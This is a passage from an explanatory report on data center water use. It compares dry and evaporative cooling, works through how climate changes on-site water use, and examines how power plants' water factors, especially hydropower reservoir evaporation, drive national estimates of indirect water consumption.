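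An inefficient air-cooled chiller on an extremely hot afternoon might come close to the 25–35% figure, but Han and colleagues use a much smaller effect in their own example. They assume that evaporation lowers peak PUE by 0.15. Going from 1.35 to 1.20 would cut the site's demand by 11%, near the bottom of the 10–35% range they collect from industry statements. Amazon also needed to justify a large water supply, so 25–35% is better read as an upper estimate for the worst hours than as a typical saving, and it should not be used in an annual calculation.

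### Why warmer liquid weakens the trade

Dry cooling uses extra electricity mainly because servers have needed coolant colder than summer air. Liquid-cooled AI servers can run with much warmer coolant because liquid removes heat from chips more effectively than air does.

A dry cooler's approach is the gap between the temperature of the outside air and that of the liquid leaving the cooler, and 5 °C is a common rule of thumb. If the racks accept liquid at 45 °C, a dry cooler can supply it without a chiller until the outside air reaches 40 °C. Han and colleagues give 29 °C as an example for the loop that serves air-cooled servers, which a dry cooler with the same approach could supply only up to 24 °C outdoors. A site with the 29 °C loop would need a chiller or evaporation on many ordinary summer days, while a site with the 45 °C loop would need them only in extreme heat.

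Zhang and colleagues find that dry coolers alone could cool racks that accept water at 49 °C, without chillers, for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone they modeled. With evaporative cooling, 33 °C was enough. At 45 °C, dry coolers would meet the same standard on 77% of the world's land area. Chip makers are moving toward warmer cooling water, and Nvidia says its Vera Rubin systems can take water at up to 45 °C.

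Dry cooling was often more efficient in these simulations, with a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 76% of 589 combinations of climate zone and water temperature. Its median PUE was 1.075, against 1.083 for evaporative cooling. This was because the simulated towers kept their spray pumps running whenever the air was above freezing, while the dry coolers' fans could run slowly for most of the year. A better-controlled tower would turn off its pumps when it didn't need them, so the result is due more to unnecessary pumping than to evaporative cooling itself. A difference of 0.008 in either direction is still much smaller than the 6.4 to 10.2% in Nevada.

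There are three reasons not to assume that the trade has disappeared.

A chip that can accept 45 °C water saves nothing until the operator raises the water temperature, and operators don't generally run their racks this warm yet. Zhang and colleagues use 30 °C to represent common practice, which would limit an unassisted dry cooler with a 5 °C approach to outdoor temperatures of 25 °C or less.

Second, warmer chips leak more current and draw more power. PUE can't show this increase because the extra power counts as IT electricity. When Zhang and colleagues added server power to cooling power for evaporative systems, the total was lowest with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco, although PUE kept falling at higher temperatures. Better cold plates might prevent this increase in future chips, but Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether Nvidia's new systems avoid it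 at 45 °C.

The third reason is that air still carries away 20% or more of the heat in liquid-cooled AI racks, and that air has to be cooler than the liquid. In a 100 MW data center full of such racks, at least 20 MW of heat would still need a colder loop, with a chiller or evaporative assistance on warm days. Storage and ordinary servers in the same building add to that load. Han and colleagues report that at an AI campus in Wisconsin, dry coolers serve the liquid-cooled AI servers, while the other servers get evaporative assistance for up to 480 hours a year, about 5% of the time.

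### What the large operators are building

In *Sustainable by design* (2024), Microsoft announced a data center design for AI workloads that evaporates no water for cooling. Liquid circulates between the chips and chillers in a closed loop, and the chillers release the heat into the air. GlobalSpec's *Zero-water cooling for data centers* explains that the newer chip-level cooling allows warmer water, which lets the chillers run more efficiently.

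The transition is slow. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's upcoming data centers to use closed-loop, zero-water evaporation design* reports that every Microsoft data center designed since August 2024 will use this system. Pilots in Phoenix and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, are planned for 2026, and most of the new sites will come online from late 2027. Existing sites will keep their mix of air and water cooling.

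Microsoft expects its new design to save more than 125 million liters of water a year per data center. At the company's average WUE of 0.30 at the time, a site with an average IT load of about 48 MW would use that much. The saving would be almost four times as large for the same site at Google's average WUE. Thurrott's *Microsoft’s New Datacenter Design Uses No Water for Cooling* quotes the company as expecting a "nominal increase" in annual energy use compared with its evaporative designs. "Nominal" is vague, but a small increase is plausible if the water is warm enough for the chillers to do little work.

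Priest and Solomon put Microsoft's average WUE at 0.27 in 2025, down from 2.3 in the early 2000s, and say that about 90% of the data centers it owns have "low- to zero-water" cooling. That label describes the cooling method, so a site with the label can still use a lot of water in a hot desert. It includes cooling with outside air and evaporative assistance, the method that produced the WUE of 2.24 in Phoenix.

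According to Grizzel, Oracle plans to use non-evaporative liquid cooling in new AI data centers in New Mexico, Michigan, Wisconsin and Texas. Meta's Indiana site will also circulate liquid through its servers but will evaporate water outdoors in hot weather. Amazon has chosen evaporative cooling for its Louisiana campuses and pledged up to $400 million for local water infrastructure to support them.

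Google chooses a cooling design for each site. At one data center, it chose air cooling because the Colorado River was already short of water, and accepted higher energy use as a result, according to Latitude Media's *Where does the AI boom leave Google's data center cooling strategy*. Google still expects to use water at most of its sites. Only four of the 23 US locations in its 2025 environmental report were air-cooled, according to Han and colleagues.

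## How local climate changes water use

The amount of water the same cooling equipment uses varies from place to place and from hour to hour. Most of this variation comes from the temperature and humidity of the outside air.

### Air temperature and wet-bulb temperature

An ordinary thermometer measures air temperature, which engineers call dry-bulb temperature. If the bulb is wrapped in a wet wick, water evaporates from the wick and cools the thermometer to the wet-bulb temperature. Water evaporates quickly in dry air, so the wet-bulb temperature there can be 20 °C below the air temperature, while in fog the two are equal.

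Each type of cooling device responds to these temperatures differently:

- Air temperature limits a dry cooler.
- Wet-bulb temperature limits a cooling tower. Zhang and colleagues assume that when the chiller is running, the tower cools water to 5 °C above the wet-bulb temperature.
- Both temperatures matter for evaporative assistance. Air temperature determines when spraying starts, and the gap between air and wet-bulb temperature limits how much the spray can cool the air.

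Data centers that blow outside air through the server rooms also have to keep humidity within limits. *Sustainable Data Centers* (Weller and Nichols, 2026), a simulation study from the engineering firm Tetra Tech, limits the air entering the servers to 10 to 29.4 °C and 8 to 80% relative humidity.

### The hour-by-hour calculation

A simulated annual WUE is the result of 8,760 calculations, one for each hour of the year. For each hour, the model goes through these steps:

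1. Take the air temperature, humidity and pressure from a weather file.
2. Choose the cooling mode. The chiller stays off in hours when free cooling is enough, which for a tower means cold, dry weather, according to ENERGY STAR's *Consider Water-Side Economizers*.
3. Add up the heat from the servers, the electrical losses and, if the chiller is on, its compressor.
4. Find the airflow the tower needs, and multiply it by the moisture that each kilogram of air picks up. This gives the evaporation, to which the model adds blowdown and drift.
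5. Calculate the electricity used by compressors, fans and pumps.

Dividing the year's total water use by the year's IT electricity use gives the WUE. Dividing the facility's total electricity use by the same figure gives the PUE, so a single simulation produces consistent values for both.

The calculation has to be hourly because many systems use no water below a certain temperature. Suppose a site sprays water only when the outside air is above 29.4 °C, and a day warms from 22 °C at dawn to 36 °C in the afternoon. The midpoint is 29 °C, so a calculation using the day's average temperature would show no water use, even though the site sprays for much of the afternoon.

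Simulations usually use weather data for a typical year, which is built from many years of observations and leaves out the most extreme summers. *A Dataset for Research on Water Sustainability* (2024) instead gives hourly water efficiency for major US cities in the actual years 2019 to 2023.

### Three hours worked by hand

Zhang and colleagues assume that air leaves a wet tower saturated, meaning that it holds as much water vapor as it can. The evaporation then follows from the condition of the air before and after the tower:

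**liters per kWh of heat = 3,600 × moisture gained / energy gained**

Moisture is in kilograms and energy in kilojoules, both per kilogram of dry air. The number 3,600 is the number of kilojoules in a kilowatt-hour. The table gives the formula's results for a hot dry afternoon, a hot humid afternoon and a cool hour, all at sea-level pressure. The air is assumed to leave the tower 8 °C above the wet-bulb temperature, roughly halfway between the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the tower.

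| | Hot and dry | Hot and humid | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 40 °C | 33 °C | 10 °C |
| Relative humidity | 15% | 65% | 70% |
| Wet-bulb temperature | 20.4 °C | 27.4 °C | 7.4 °C |
| Moisture gained (grams per kg of dry air) | 17.8 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| Energy gained (kJ per kg of dry air) | 33.7 | 45.3 | 19.7 |
| Liters per kWh of heat | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The next step is to determine whether the chiller runs. Weller and Nichols's simulated data center supplies its cooling equipment with water at 24 °C. A tower that cools water to 5 °C above the wet-bulb temperature would produce water at 25.4 °C in the dry hour, 32.4 °C in the humid hour and 12.4 °C in the cool hour. The chiller therefore runs in both hot hours, when the tower's water is too warm, and stays off in the cool one.

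Electrical losses add 7% to the servers' heat, the figure Weller and Nichols use. Suppose the compressor adds another 10% in the dry hour and 15% in the humid hour, when it has to move heat into warmer water. The towers then evaporate about 2.2 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity in the dry hour (1.9 × 1.07 × 1.10), 1.6 in the humid hour and 1.1 in the cool hour. For the earlier example of a 100 MW data center, that is roughly 220,000, 160,000 and 110,000 liters in the hour. At four cycles of concentration, the towers would take in a third more water than they evaporate.

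In the cool hour the operator would probably slow the fans, so the air would leave the tower warmer. If it left at 22 °C instead of 15.4 °C, evaporation would fall by only about 3%.

The wet-bulb temperature determines how cold the tower can make the water, but not how much water evaporates. Fog at 20.4 °C has the same wet-bulb temperature as the hot dry hour, so the tower could supply equally cold water. In the fog, it would evaporate only about 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour of heat instead of 1.9, because the cooler incoming air would take up some of the heat by warming.

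### Where simulated WUE values come from

Most simulated WUEs in national and state studies come from a model that Lei and Masanet (2020) developed in *Statistical analysis for predicting location-specific data center PUE and its improvement potential*. Masanet traced the sources behind 27 studies that estimated direct water use. Ten of them used simulated values, all of which trace back to this model.

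In their 2020 paper, Lei and Masanet predicted PUE in different places and found that climate was the most important factor for systems that use tower water for free cooling. Their 2022 paper, *Climate- and technology-specific PUE and WUE estimations for U.S. data centers*, extends the approach to water. It combines the physics of cooling equipment with statistics on how data centers operate to give a range of PUEs and WUEs for each design in each climate. Well-run sites are at the low end of the range.

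LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* applies these models to the whole country. It defines 18 combinations of data center type and cooling system. For each one, the model draws 50 sets of operating conditions at random from plausible ranges, then simulates each set with weather data from every US weather station. The total is more than a million simulations, which implies over 1,100 stations.

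A million simulations can cover the country's weather thoroughly, but they can't correct errors in the model's equations or assumed operating practices. Two studies that use values from this model may agree because they share its assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with metered water use.

Lei and colleagues used the same approach for their review. Within each design, favorable climates and efficient operation gave low WUEs and PUEs, while hot or humid climates and poor operation gave high ones. The ranges for each design therefore reflect both climate and operation, and overstate the effect of climate alone. Chen and Wemhoff (2023) isolated the effect of location by modeling one generic 400 kW data center at 925 US locations, but they reported how much free cooling reduces carbon and scarcity-weighted water footprints, not how WUE differs between locations.

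### Liquid cooling in 19 climate zones

The best numbers for a single fixed design come from Zhang and colleagues, who simulated a 10 kW liquid-cooled rack and its cooling equipment over a typical year in each city. The results can be scaled up because large data centers use many identical units. The WUE range given earlier for wet towers, 0.38 to 2.63, is sevenfold.

Data centers used the most water in hot, dry regions, and their use was highest in climate zone 0B. ASHRAE numbers climate zones from 0 (extremely hot) to 8 (subarctic) and marks dry zones with a B. Data centers in colder zones used less water because evaporation removes less of the heat there and the cooling towers operate without water below freezing.

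The spread across the United States should be smaller than sevenfold. The sevenfold range includes zone 0B, which covers places such as Abu Dhabi, and no part of the US mainland is in zone 0. The range also includes the effect of rack water temperature.

Climate also determines how much electricity an operator saves by cooling the racks with warmer water. Raising the water temperature from 20 to 35 °C cut the electricity used for cooling by 13 to 60% with cooling towers and by 21 to 59% with dry coolers. Hot places saved the most because cold places can already turn off their chillers for most of the year.

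Above a certain rack water temperature, dry cooling uses no more electricity than evaporative cooling. This crossover temperature varies by climate zone and is higher in dry zones, where the wet-bulb temperature is far below the air temperature and evaporation helps most. The thresholds given earlier for running without a chiller help explain the crossover. Between 33 and 49 °C, towers need no chiller in any zone, while dry coolers in the hottest places may still need one. Of the 57 cities, only Abu Dhabi had higher thresholds, at 34 °C for towers and 50 °C for dry coolers.

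The crossover also depends on the model of fan power. Based on measurements, Zhang and colleagues assume that fan power rises with airflow to the power of 1.5, rather than the ideal power of 3. At half its full airflow, a fan in their model draws 35% of full power, compared with 13% for an ideal fan. Dry coolers rely more on their fans than cooling towers do, so an ideal fan would probably make dry cooling competitive at a lower water temperature.

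### El Paso over a day and a year

A single site's water use varies widely over the year, which an annual average doesn't show. Weller and Nichols simulated a data center with a constant 1 MW IT load in El Paso and in Houston, chosen to represent the dry and humid ends of Texas's climate. El Paso's peak temperatures are higher, but most of its hours are milder and drier than Houston's.

One study compared four cooling systems: chillers with dry coolers, outside air with direct evaporative assistance, chillers with coolers that can run wet or dry, and chillers with cooling towers. Masanet uses the study's El Paso results to show how much peak WUE can exceed the average, depending on the cooling system, the hour and the month.

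The day described earlier, which warms from 22 to 36 °C, would be an ordinary summer day in El Paso. In Weller and Nichols's outside-air system, the servers can take in air at up to 29.4 °C and warm it by 11.1 °C. The system doesn't need to spray water at dawn. At 36 °C, evaporation has to cool the incoming air by 6.6 °C. This removes about 59% as much heat as the servers and electrical equipment give off. Evaporation uses 1.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of heat removed, so the system uses about 0.95 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity.

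Cooling towers would use more water on the same day, but the amount would vary less. If relative humidity fell from 45% at dawn to 20% in the afternoon, the method used for the three hours above would give about 1.5 liters at dawn and 2.1 liters in the afternoon.

Water use also varies by season. On a winter day that never gets above 15 °C, the outside-air system needs no water for cooling, while cooling towers still evaporate about a liter per kilowatt-hour. A site with evaporative assistance can therefore have a low annual WUE and still use about a liter per kilowatt-hour on summer afternoons.

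### The same data center in three places

The table compares how much water the same data center would evaporate in a hot dry place, a hot humid place and a cool place under four cooling designs. The figures are in liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity and are based on the three hours worked out earlier.

| Design | Hot and dry | Hot and humid | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller with cooling tower | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
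| Outside air with direct assistance, tower-cooled chiller as backup | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Outside air with direct assistance, air-cooled chiller as backup | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry cooler, with racks that accept 45 °C liquid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With cooling towers, the dry site uses the most water and the cool site the least. But with the design in the second row, the humid site uses slightly more than the dry one, because spraying would make its air too humid. Cooling that air from 33 to 29.4 °C by evaporation would raise its relative humidity to about 85%, above Weller and Nichols's limit of 80%. The operator therefore has to close off the outside air and run the chiller, whose tower evaporates 1.6 liters.

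The gap is larger in less extreme heat. At 33 °C in dry air, spraying would take about 0.5 liters, less than a third of what the tower-cooled backup uses in humid air at the same temperature. A humid site with this design could therefore use more water over a year than a dry one. This may partly explain why Lei and colleagues found high WUEs in humid climates while Zhang and colleagues found the highest in dry ones. Some of the designs Lei and colleagues studied use towers only as a backup, while the towers in Zhang and colleagues' study run nearly all year.

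If an air-cooled chiller replaces the backup, only the dry site uses water in these three hours. The dry cooler uses none at any site, but it reaches its limit at 40 °C and would also need a chiller or a spray in hotter weather.

*When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?* (Mokkapati and Das, 2026) compares dry coolers with coolers that spray water into the incoming air, for the same 10 MW facility in 12 western US cities. Both types had to supply liquid at 41.7 °C. In Phoenix and Las Vegas, dry coolers could not do this at the air temperature exceeded for 2% of the year, about 175 hours. In Tucson, they failed only at the higher temperature exceeded for 0.4% of the year, about 35 hours.

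Where both systems worked, spraying cut the electricity used for heat rejection by a median of 30.5%. With the same equipment, each kilowatt-hour saved took between 30 and 210 liters of water on site, depending on location. The earlier calculation implies that Google's two Nevada data centers use only about 9 to 15 liters per kilowatt-hour saved. One likely reason for the difference is that the spraying system reduces only fan power, whereas cooling towers can replace a chiller's compressor work.

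These results need some caution because the lead author works for a company that makes industrial cooling equipment, and the temperature at which spraying starts in the model is proprietary. Mokkapati and Das also chose cities where spraying was likely to work well and left out humid climates. The finding that dry coolers fail in Phoenix and Las Vegas is more solid, because it depends mainly on how hot the air gets.

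### Whether climate or design matters more

Design usually changes direct water use more than climate does. In the table, the towers evaporate twice as much water in the hot dry hour as in the cool hour, while changing the design can reduce evaporation in the hot dry hour from 2.2 liters to zero. EPRI, a research institute funded by electric utilities, gives annual figures for a 150 MW facility of 970 million gallons with conventional water-cooled chillers and 69 million with liquid-cooled racks and dry coolers. That 14-fold difference is twice the largest difference Zhang and colleagues found across climates and water temperatures. EPRI's 970 million gallon figure may be somewhat high, since it works out to 2.8 liters per kilowatt-hour even if the facility runs at full load all year.

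Control settings can affect water use as much as the choice of equipment. Zhang and colleagues simulated the same towers in the same cities and found that starting to spray at 30 °C instead of 1 °C brought the median WUE close to zero.

The review *The water use of data center workloads* ranks eight factors by how much they affect the water used per unit of computing. Cooling system type ranks fourth, the operating efficiency of the building fifth and climate zone sixth. Server efficiency, the water intensity of the grid and server utilization rank higher because the measure includes water used at power plants. The ranking also depends on the range of values the review tested for each factor, so climate may matter most to a company that has already fixed its design and is choosing between Phoenix and Seattle.

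Climate has the most influence at sites with evaporative assistance, because whether they use any water depends on the weather, as Microsoft's sites in Phoenix and northern Europe illustrate. At sites where cooling towers run all year, climate changes the amount by a factor of about two in the hours used as worked examples, and by more where temperatures stay below freezing for long periods. With dry coolers and air-cooled chillers, hot weather mainly raises electricity use.

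An analyst estimating a site's direct water use first needs to know its cooling design and control settings. If the site has evaporative assistance, hourly local weather is just as important, and a national average WUE could be much too high or much too low. Data from real fleets are harder to interpret than simulations because operators consider climate when choosing a design. If operators in hot, dry places avoid cooling towers to save scarce water, as Google did at one site, data centers there can have lower WUEs than those in cooler places where towers are common.

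## Water used to generate the electricity

The second term of the accounting equation, IT electricity × PUE × EWIF, gives the water that power plants use to generate a data center's electricity. It is usually larger than the water used on site, but less certain, mainly because analysts disagree about how much reservoir evaporation to attribute to hydropower.

### How much water power plants consume

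Coal plants, nuclear plants and most large gas plants drive a turbine with steam, then condense the steam so that they can boil the water again. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, a paper from a Washington think tank, describes the main ways to cool the condenser:

- A once-through plant draws water from a river or lake, runs it through the condenser and returns almost all of it, warmer.
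- A recirculating plant cools the same water again and again, usually in evaporative towers like those at data centers. More than 60% of US steam-driven capacity works this way.
- A dry-cooled plant blows air over a large radiator. This cuts water consumption by more than 90%, but the fans take 1 to 1.5% of the plant's output, compared with 0.5% for a wet tower, and the plant performs much worse on hot days.

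A plant's water consumption depends mostly on how much waste heat reaches the condenser. Nuclear plants turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so they shed about 2 kWh of heat for every kWh they generate. A typical tower consumes 1.24 liters per kWh of heat, as worked out earlier, so a nuclear plant consumes about 2.5 liters per kWh of electricity. Coal plants send less heat to the condenser because they are somewhat more efficient and lose part of their heat up the chimney. Combined-cycle gas plants consume less because most of their electricity comes from a gas-burning turbine that doesn't need a condenser. Only a smaller second turbine, which runs on steam made with the hot exhaust, needs one.

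Guidi and Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, use the following factors, drawn from two literature reviews:

| Source of electricity | Liters consumed per kWh |
|---|---|
| Hydropower | 8.0 (disputed) |
| Nuclear | 2.5 |
| Coal | 1.9 |
| Gas | 0.7 |
| Solar | 0.1 |
| Wind | 0 |

A grid's EWIF is the average of these factors, weighted by each source's share of generation. A grid with 40% gas, 20% nuclear, 15% coal, 15% wind and 10% hydropower would have an EWIF of about 1.9, with hydropower accounting for 43% of it. ITIF's figures for US regions range from 0.13 gallons (0.5 liters) per kWh in California, which has a lot of solar power, to 2.1 gallons (7.9 liters) in the Pacific Northwest, which has a lot of hydropower.

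A power source with a low water-use factor can still consume a lot of water in total. According to a Sierra Club analysis reported in Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026), Texas gas plants consumed 56 billion gallons in 2024, coal plants 34 billion and nuclear plants 26 billion. Gas plants consumed the most because they generate so much of the state's electricity. These plants serve every customer in Texas, so the headline's comparison doesn't show how much of their water use is due to data centers.

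Many published factors rest on old data. Masanet traced the EWIF in Jha and colleagues' projection to 2030 back to a paper that used data from 1995 to 2000. The example factors in ISO/IEC's WUE standard date from 2002. Masanet estimated that some of the fossil and nuclear data behind Guidi and Dominici's factors could be up to 43 years old, while those behind LBNL's national report were no more than five years old. LBNL's hydropower data were 10 to 23 years old. Old factors can be too high or too low. The United States has since replaced much of its coal power with gas, which consumes less water, but federal rules have also pushed new plants away from once-through cooling and toward cooling towers, which consume slightly more.

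Some factors include only water used at the power plant, while others also include water used upstream, for example to clean coal or refine oil.

### Why withdrawal factors are so much higher

Withdrawal factors can exceed 200 liters per kWh because of once-through cooling, which removes heat by warming water and needs far more water than evaporation does. ITIF reports that once-through plants discharge water about 17 °F (9.4 °C) warmer than the stream in summer. Warming a liter of water that much absorbs about 40 kilojoules, while evaporating it absorbs about 2,430. A nuclear plant would have to withdraw about 180 liters to carry away 2 kWh of heat, over 70 times what a cooling tower would evaporate.

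Once-through and recirculating power plants consume similar amounts of water, partly because once-through plants return warm water to the river, which makes the river evaporate faster. ITIF cites US Geological Survey estimates for 2015 that work out to about 1.7 liters per kWh for once-through plants and 1.9 for recirculating ones.

### The hydropower dispute

Hydropower plants have no steam to condense, but water evaporates from the reservoirs behind their dams. An analyst has to make two choices to convert this evaporation into liters per kWh, and Masanet calls the conventions for those choices arbitrary.

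Analysts estimating hydropower's water use first choose between gross and net evaporation. Gross evaporation is all the water that evaporates from the reservoir today, which they can estimate from its surface area and the local climate. Net evaporation subtracts the water that the river, soil and plants lost to the air before the dam existed. It is a better measure of the dam's effect, but it requires estimating past losses from a landscape that has been under water for decades.

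The analyst also has to decide how much of the reservoir evaporation to assign to electricity, because many reservoirs also store irrigation water, control floods and provide recreation. Assigning all of it to electricity makes sense for a dam that only generates power, but at other dams this assigns none to the farms and cities that also depend on the reservoir. Dividing the evaporation equally among the uses avoids this problem but assigns as much to boating as to irrigation.

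Suppose a reservoir loses 10 billion liters a year, the valley lost 6 billion before the dam, the reservoir has four uses, and its turbines generate 500 million kWh. The same dam then has four possible factors, in liters per kWh:

| | All charged to electricity | Shared equally among four uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gross evaporation | 20 | 5 |
| Net evaporation | 8 | 2 |

The effect is even larger in a real US case that Masanet takes from a 2016 study by Grubert. Hydropower consumes 84 liters per kWh if all gross evaporation is attributed to electricity, but 4.32 if net evaporation is divided equally among all uses. The first value is 34 times the figure for nuclear power in the table above, and the second is less than twice that figure.

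There is also a case for setting the factor to zero, because a reservoir loses about the same amount of water to evaporation whether or not a new data center connects to the grid. River flow limits how much electricity the dam can generate, so other plants have to supply most of the extra electricity. A factor that includes reservoir evaporation divides the grid's existing water consumption among its customers, but it probably overstates how much a new data center would add to that consumption.

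Few studies explain which approach they took. Masanet found that 85% of the studies with indirect estimates neither acknowledged hydropower in their EWIFs nor explained how they counted its evaporation. Only three discussed how they allocated evaporation to electricity, and two of those didn't say whether they used gross or net evaporation.

Guidance by Reig and colleagues (2020) for the World Resources Institute counts all the water that passes through hydropower turbines as withdrawn, even though it flows on downstream. This can make a region's withdrawal factor more than 1,000 times its consumption factor.

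### Two national totals

The most widely cited national estimate, from LBNL, is that US data centers indirectly consumed nearly 800 billion liters (211 billion gallons) of water in 2023. LBNL calculated an EWIF for each balancing authority, the organization that matches electricity supply and demand in its part of the grid. It based these EWIFs on generation and water consumption at individual power plants and on electricity flows between balancing authorities, then applied each one to the data centers in that authority's area.

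Guidi and Dominici used a simpler method for a smaller group of sites. They located 472 hyperscale data centers, estimated their electricity use from their power capacity, and multiplied it by the average water factor for the local balancing authority's generation mix.

| | LBNL | Guidi and Dominici |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All US data centers, 2023 | 472 hyperscale sites, year to March 2026 |
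| Electricity | 176 TWh | 116 TWh |
| Indirect consumption | About 800 billion liters | 226 billion liters |
| Liters per kWh | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Indirect consumption with hydropower at zero | Not given | 128 billion liters (1.1 per kWh) |

LBNL's total is 3.5 times as large. LBNL covers data centers that use 1.5 times as much electricity and assigns 2.3 times as much water to each kWh, so more of the gap comes from the EWIF than from the difference in coverage.

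Hydropower is the most likely reason for the higher EWIF. LBNL's average for all US electricity is 4.35 liters per kWh, while ITIF's figure for thermoelectric plants, which run on steam, is about 1.8 (0.47 gallons). These plants generated nearly 80% of US electricity in 2023, so they account for about 1.4 liters of LBNL's average. Hydropower generated about 6%, so it would have to consume around 50 liters per kWh to account for the rest. This rough calculation suggests that about two-thirds of LBNL's indirect water is reservoir evaporation, and that its hydropower accounting is closer to the top of the range (84) than the bottom (4.32). Masanet, who co-wrote LBNL's report, gives the report the lowest possible score for how well it explains its hydropower accounting.

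Guidi and Dominici's total is just as sensitive to the water factor chosen for hydropower. Setting that factor to zero lowers the total by 97 billion liters, which at 8.0 liters per kWh implies about 12 TWh of hydropower. The total would be about 180 billion liters with a factor of 4.32 liters per kWh, and about 1,150 billion with a factor of 84. Their low and high scenarios for how heavily the data centers run give a much narrower range, from 188 to 291 billion liters.

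A third estimate, from the market research firm Bluefield Research, is 54 billion gallons (about 200 billion liters) in 2025, rising to 91 billion gallons by 2030, according to Water Finance & Management's *Which component of data centers presents the most risk for water?* Bluefield appears to count only thermoelectric plants. If so, its estimate is broadly consistent with LBNL's, since removing hydropower as described above would reduce LBNL's total to around 250 billion liters.

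Neither LBNL nor Guidi and Dominici adjust for power purchase agreements, the contracts through which companies pay for electricity from particular wind or solar farms. The grid average is a better guide to the water that power plants physically consume, because a data center still draws on the local grid when its contracted solar farm isn't generating. According to ITIF, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all report that 100% of their electricity is renewable. Using wind and solar water-use factors for all of it would bring their estimated indirect water use close to zero.

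### Where the indirect water use is concentrated

In Guidi and Dominici's study, three of the 24 balancing authorities hosting the sites account for 59% of the indirect water use. Direct use is more spread out, with 16 of 85 river basins accounting for 51%. A few utilities and regulators could therefore affect much of the indirect total through the power plants they approve, but reducing direct use would take decisions in many more places.

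The paper doesn't name the three, but its regional results suggest they are PJM, which serves Virginia and much of the surrounding region, and two authorities in the Pacific Northwest, Bonneville and PacifiCorp West. The two northwestern authorities rank so high largely because of hydropower. The 59% is also less certain than it appears, because the paper's regional figures add up to more than its national total. However, Guidi and Dominici report that indirect use remains more concentrated than direct use when they set hydropower to zero.

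### Ceres's 3.4 trillion gallons

*Water Behind the Watts*, an August 2026 report from the sustainability nonprofit Ceres, covers seven states that host about half of US data centers: Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona. Data centers in these states depend on about 3.4 trillion gallons of freshwater a year for their electricity, according to the report's key findings as reproduced in Maven's Notebook's *CERES REPORT* (2026). This is 16 times LBNL's total for the whole country.

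Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* notes that Ceres counted withdrawals, while LBNL counted consumption. Some of the coverage confused the two. *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026) reports the Ceres quantity as 10.4 million acre-feet that data centers "consume".

The figure is high even for a withdrawal. If the seven states use about half of the sector's electricity, it equals well over 100 liters per kWh. Steam plants alone could hardly average that much, because more than 60% of their capacity recirculates its water. Even if all the rest withdrew 180 liters per kWh, the average would be only about 70. Ceres therefore probably counts water flowing through hydropower turbines, which would also help explain why California ranks highest in its report despite having one of the lowest consumption factors in the country.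 Ceres's range for 2030, which ESG Dive gives as 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons, appears to measure withdrawals too.

Ceres's method of counting water volume has less effect on its findings about plant location. In the seven states, 78% of electricity came from plants that use water, and 66% of those plants were in areas with medium-high to extremely high water stress.

### When dry cooling saves water overall

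Switching from cooling towers to dry cooling reduces WUE but usually raises PUE, so power plants consume more. By the accounting equation, total consumption falls if:

**fall in WUE > rise in PUE × EWIF**

If WUE falls by 1.0 and PUE rises by 0.1 on a grid with an EWIF of 2, the site saves 1.0 liter per kWh of IT electricity and the power plants consume 0.2 liters more, for a net saving of 0.8 liters. The break-even EWIF is the fall in WUE divided by the rise in PUE, which is 10 here. The next table gives the net saving for the same fall in WUE on different grids, in liters per kWh of IT electricity. Negative values mean total consumption rises.

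| EWIF | PUE rises by 0.1 | PUE rises by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (gas) | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 (LBNL's average) | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| 7.9 (Pacific Northwest) | 0.21 | −0.98 |

At efficient modern sites, dry cooling nearly always uses less water in total. A difference in PUE like the one between Google's two Nevada data centers would raise a PUE of 1.2 by about 0.08 to 0.12. If dry cooling replaced towers with Google's average WUE of 1.13, total water use would rise only if the EWIF exceeded a break-even value of 9 to 15, which is higher than even the Pacific Northwest's EWIF.

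EPRI compared cooling designs for a 150 MW facility and found that dry coolers saved about 900 million gallons of water a year. The comparison leaves out the water used to generate any extra electricity, but including it would not reverse the result. At an EWIF of 2, the dry design would have to more than double the facility's electricity use to cancel the saving.

Switching to dry cooling can increase total water use when the existing system uses little water. A site with evaporative assistance and a WUE of 0.10 can save at most 0.10 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, and a PUE increase of 0.05 would cancel that saving at an EWIF of 2.

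The case for dry cooling is weaker in the hottest hours. Amazon's figure of 25–35% for summer peaks, quoted by Han and colleagues, implies that dry cooling raises PUE by about 0.4 to 0.65. Towers evaporate about 1.6 liters per kWh in the hot, humid hour worked out earlier, so the break-even EWIF falls to between 2.5 and 4 liters per kWh. Dry cooling would still save more than a liter per kWh if gas plants supplied the extra electricity, but it would increase total consumption at LBNL's average EWIF. Gas plants often meet the extra demand at such times, so their EWIF is probably the better one to use.

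*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) argues that water scarcity can worsen itself by pushing data centers toward cooling that uses more electricity, which raises water consumption at power plants and leaves less power for computing. The effect is real, but the break-even figures suggest that the extra water consumed at power plants is usually less than the water saved at the data center. Having less power for computing may matter more to operators, especially where the grid can't supply more.

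### What on-site gas generation changes

Some data centers are adding their own power plants. Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all plan to build gas plants. LBNL's estimate leaves out on-site generation, so neither its total nor its average EWIF covers the electricity from such plants.

The water use depends on the type of plant. Simple gas turbines and gas engines need little or no cooling water because they have no steam to condense, but they burn more fuel per kWh than a combined-cycle plant. A combined-cycle plant with wet cooling would consume about 0.7 liters per kWh, and dry cooling would cut that by more than 90%. All these options consume far less than LBNL's grid average of 4.5 liters per kWh, though the gap is much smaller if hydropower is counted as consuming no water.

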